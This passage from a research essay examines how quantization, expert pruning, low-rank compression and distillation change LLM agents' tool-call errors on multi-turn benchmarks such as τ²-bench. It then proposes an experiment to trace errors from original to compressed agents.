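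Two agents with the same accuracy could also use quite different amounts of computing per episode. The 4-bit Gemma scored almost the same as the original but made 29% more tool calls and took 10% more turns, which offset some of the computing that quantization saved. Failed runs can also differ greatly in the computing they use. At 2 bits, Bielik-Minitron-7B used a median of about 9,100 tokens over four steps before failing a task, while the 11B model usually failed at the first step.

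### Multi-turn tests of the other methods

Researchers have already run pruned models as agents, including on τ²-bench. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed experts from mixture-of-experts models without retraining them. Their method looks at the tokens for which the model uses an expert and averages the size of the expert's contribution. It then deletes the experts with the smallest averages in each layer. The table gives scores in percent for two very large models:

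| Model | Experts removed | Single-turn tool calls | Multi-turn tool calls | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | None | 84.0 | 35.5 | 55.4 |
| | 25% | 84.2 | 26.3 | 58.0 |
| | 50% | 78.5 | 16.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | 86.6 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| | 25% | 87.8 | 39.2 | 54.0 |
| | 50% | 84.9 | 37.1 | 52.2 |

Kimi-K2 is good evidence that a multi-turn test can reveal damage that a single-turn test misses. Removing a quarter of its experts didn't lower its single-turn score but cut its multi-turn score by a quarter. This isn't a general rule, though. Kimi-K2's score on coding-agent tasks, which also take many turns, rose slightly, and Qwen3-Coder's multi-turn score barely changed.

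The sample texts may explain part of this. For these large models, Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to remove using texts that included function calls and complete runs of coding agents. That could have protected the skills used in those texts better than other skills, as happened when the samples used to prune a Llama model included mathematics problems.

On τ²-bench telecom, Qwen3-Coder solved 50.0% of tasks on a single attempt before pruning and 47.1% after Lasby and colleagues removed half its experts. The rate at which it solved the same task three times in a row fell about twice as far, from 32.5% to 26.3%. Requiring repeated success may therefore reveal unreliability that the single-attempt average doesn't show. However, both rates were higher than the original model's with only a quarter of the experts removed, so noise could account for much of the difference.

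The choice of which experts to prune matters for agents too. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that considers which experts work together. When this method and the one from Lasby and colleagues each removed half the experts, this one scored up to 6.1 points higher on a benchmark of difficult coding tasks.

Kimi's multi-turn score could have halved because the model calls the same wrong tools more often, or because it loses track of the conversation in a new way. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

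*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) sorts distilled agents' errors into types such as repeated failure, premature completion and planning mistakes. In one group of student models, repeated failure appeared in 20% of runs after training on the teacher's own runs, compared with 9% when the teacher instead supplied the next step in runs the student had begun.

The difference makes sense because the teacher's runs contain few mistakes to recover from. With Qwen3-8B as the student, 85% of the histories in the student's own runs contained an earlier uncorrected error, compared with 19% in the teacher's. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also describes how one early deviation can put a student in a situation missing from its training, where it makes further errors. These figures compare ways of training a student, so they don't show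 which failures its teacher shares.

Agents running on low-rank compressed models have been studied the least. *AA-SVD* (2026), like other low-rank papers, tests perplexity and short questions. A product from Multiverse Computing (2026) comes closer to an agent test. The company used tensor decomposition, a relative of SVD, to cut a model from 117 billion parameters to 59 billion, and offers the result as a basis for agents. But this is a vendor's account of its own product, and the method compresses the structure of a mixture-of-experts model, so it is weak evidence about ordinary truncated SVD.

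Nobody seems to have traced individual tool-call errors from an original agent to its pruned, low-rank and distilled versions.

### The missing experiment

The obvious experiment would repeat the telecom study with all four methods on one model. That model should make some error regularly but not constantly. Gemma-4-31B qualifies, since 19.5% of its telecom calls named a missing tool. Llama-3.1-8B would be easier to use because compressed versions already exist, but a model of that size may fail so often that compression can add few errors. A short trial run would show whether it does.

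| Version | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Original, run twice | Shows how much the error counts change without compression |
| 4-bit AWQ | Checks that the known amplification appears again |
| Wanda pruning | Tests deleted weights |
| SVD-LLM | Tests a low-rank method that people might actually use |
| Pruned model, then distilled | Tests a student that inherits some of its teacher's weights |
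| Same pruned model, retrained on ordinary text | Separates the teacher's influence from that of retraining |

*LowRankArena* (2026), a standardized platform for evaluating SVD-compressed models, could help with the low-rank version.

The compressed versions should be about equally disturbed. One way is to adjust each method until the same share of single-turn answers flips, for example 10%. Matching the flip rate suits the conjecture better than matching file size, because the conjecture is about the effect of a disturbance of a given size. It is also safer than matching accuracy, which can stay flat while many answers flip. A second set at 25% would show when the pattern stops holding. The distilled student may always differ from its teacher on more than 10% of answers, in which case its results belong only in the 25% set.

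Each version should attempt the 114 telecom tasks four times, as in the original study. That makes 456 episodes per run and about 3,200 across seven runs, less than a quarter of the number in the main comparison by Jang and colleagues. The second set would bring the total to roughly 5,000. Because the prompt mattered so much in Hu's study, at least the original and the 4-bit version should also be tested with a second prompt.

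The error budget should be large, perhaps 30 failed calls, so that the researchers can see whether agents that are stuck after ten failures would eventually recover. They could then use the same logs to calculate $S(K)$ for every smaller budget. A separate run, in which the agent is told in advance that it has a limit of two failed calls, would test whether the calculated $S(2)$ still holds when the agent can adapt to the limit.

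Evaluators need to log the probabilities of the leading tokens whenever the agent chooses between a tool call and a message, and again when it chooses the tool's name. When the versions run freely, they soon reach different situations, so the margins between their leading tokens' probabilities are no longer comparable. Evaluators should therefore also have each version choose the next action at fixed points in the original model's episodes. Some of these points should follow an error, because error-free histories provide little evidence about recovery.

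The researchers should count the first call to each wrong tool in an episode separately from later repeats. They should also read a sample of episodes for mistakes that produce no error message. They have to compare recovery rates on the same tasks for every version. If an error type appears in none of the original model's 114 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 2.6% of tasks, so a few cases after compression wouldn't show that the error type is new.

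If the conjecture is right, all four methods at the milder setting will mostly make the original agent's errors more frequent, and the extra errors will come from decisions with small margins. Results for a method would count against the conjecture if a type of error went from no tasks to a tenth of them, or if the compressed agent often failed where the original had chosen correctly by a wide margin. A third possibility is that the old errors become more frequent because the margins shift in one direction, as they did in the pruned reasoning models.
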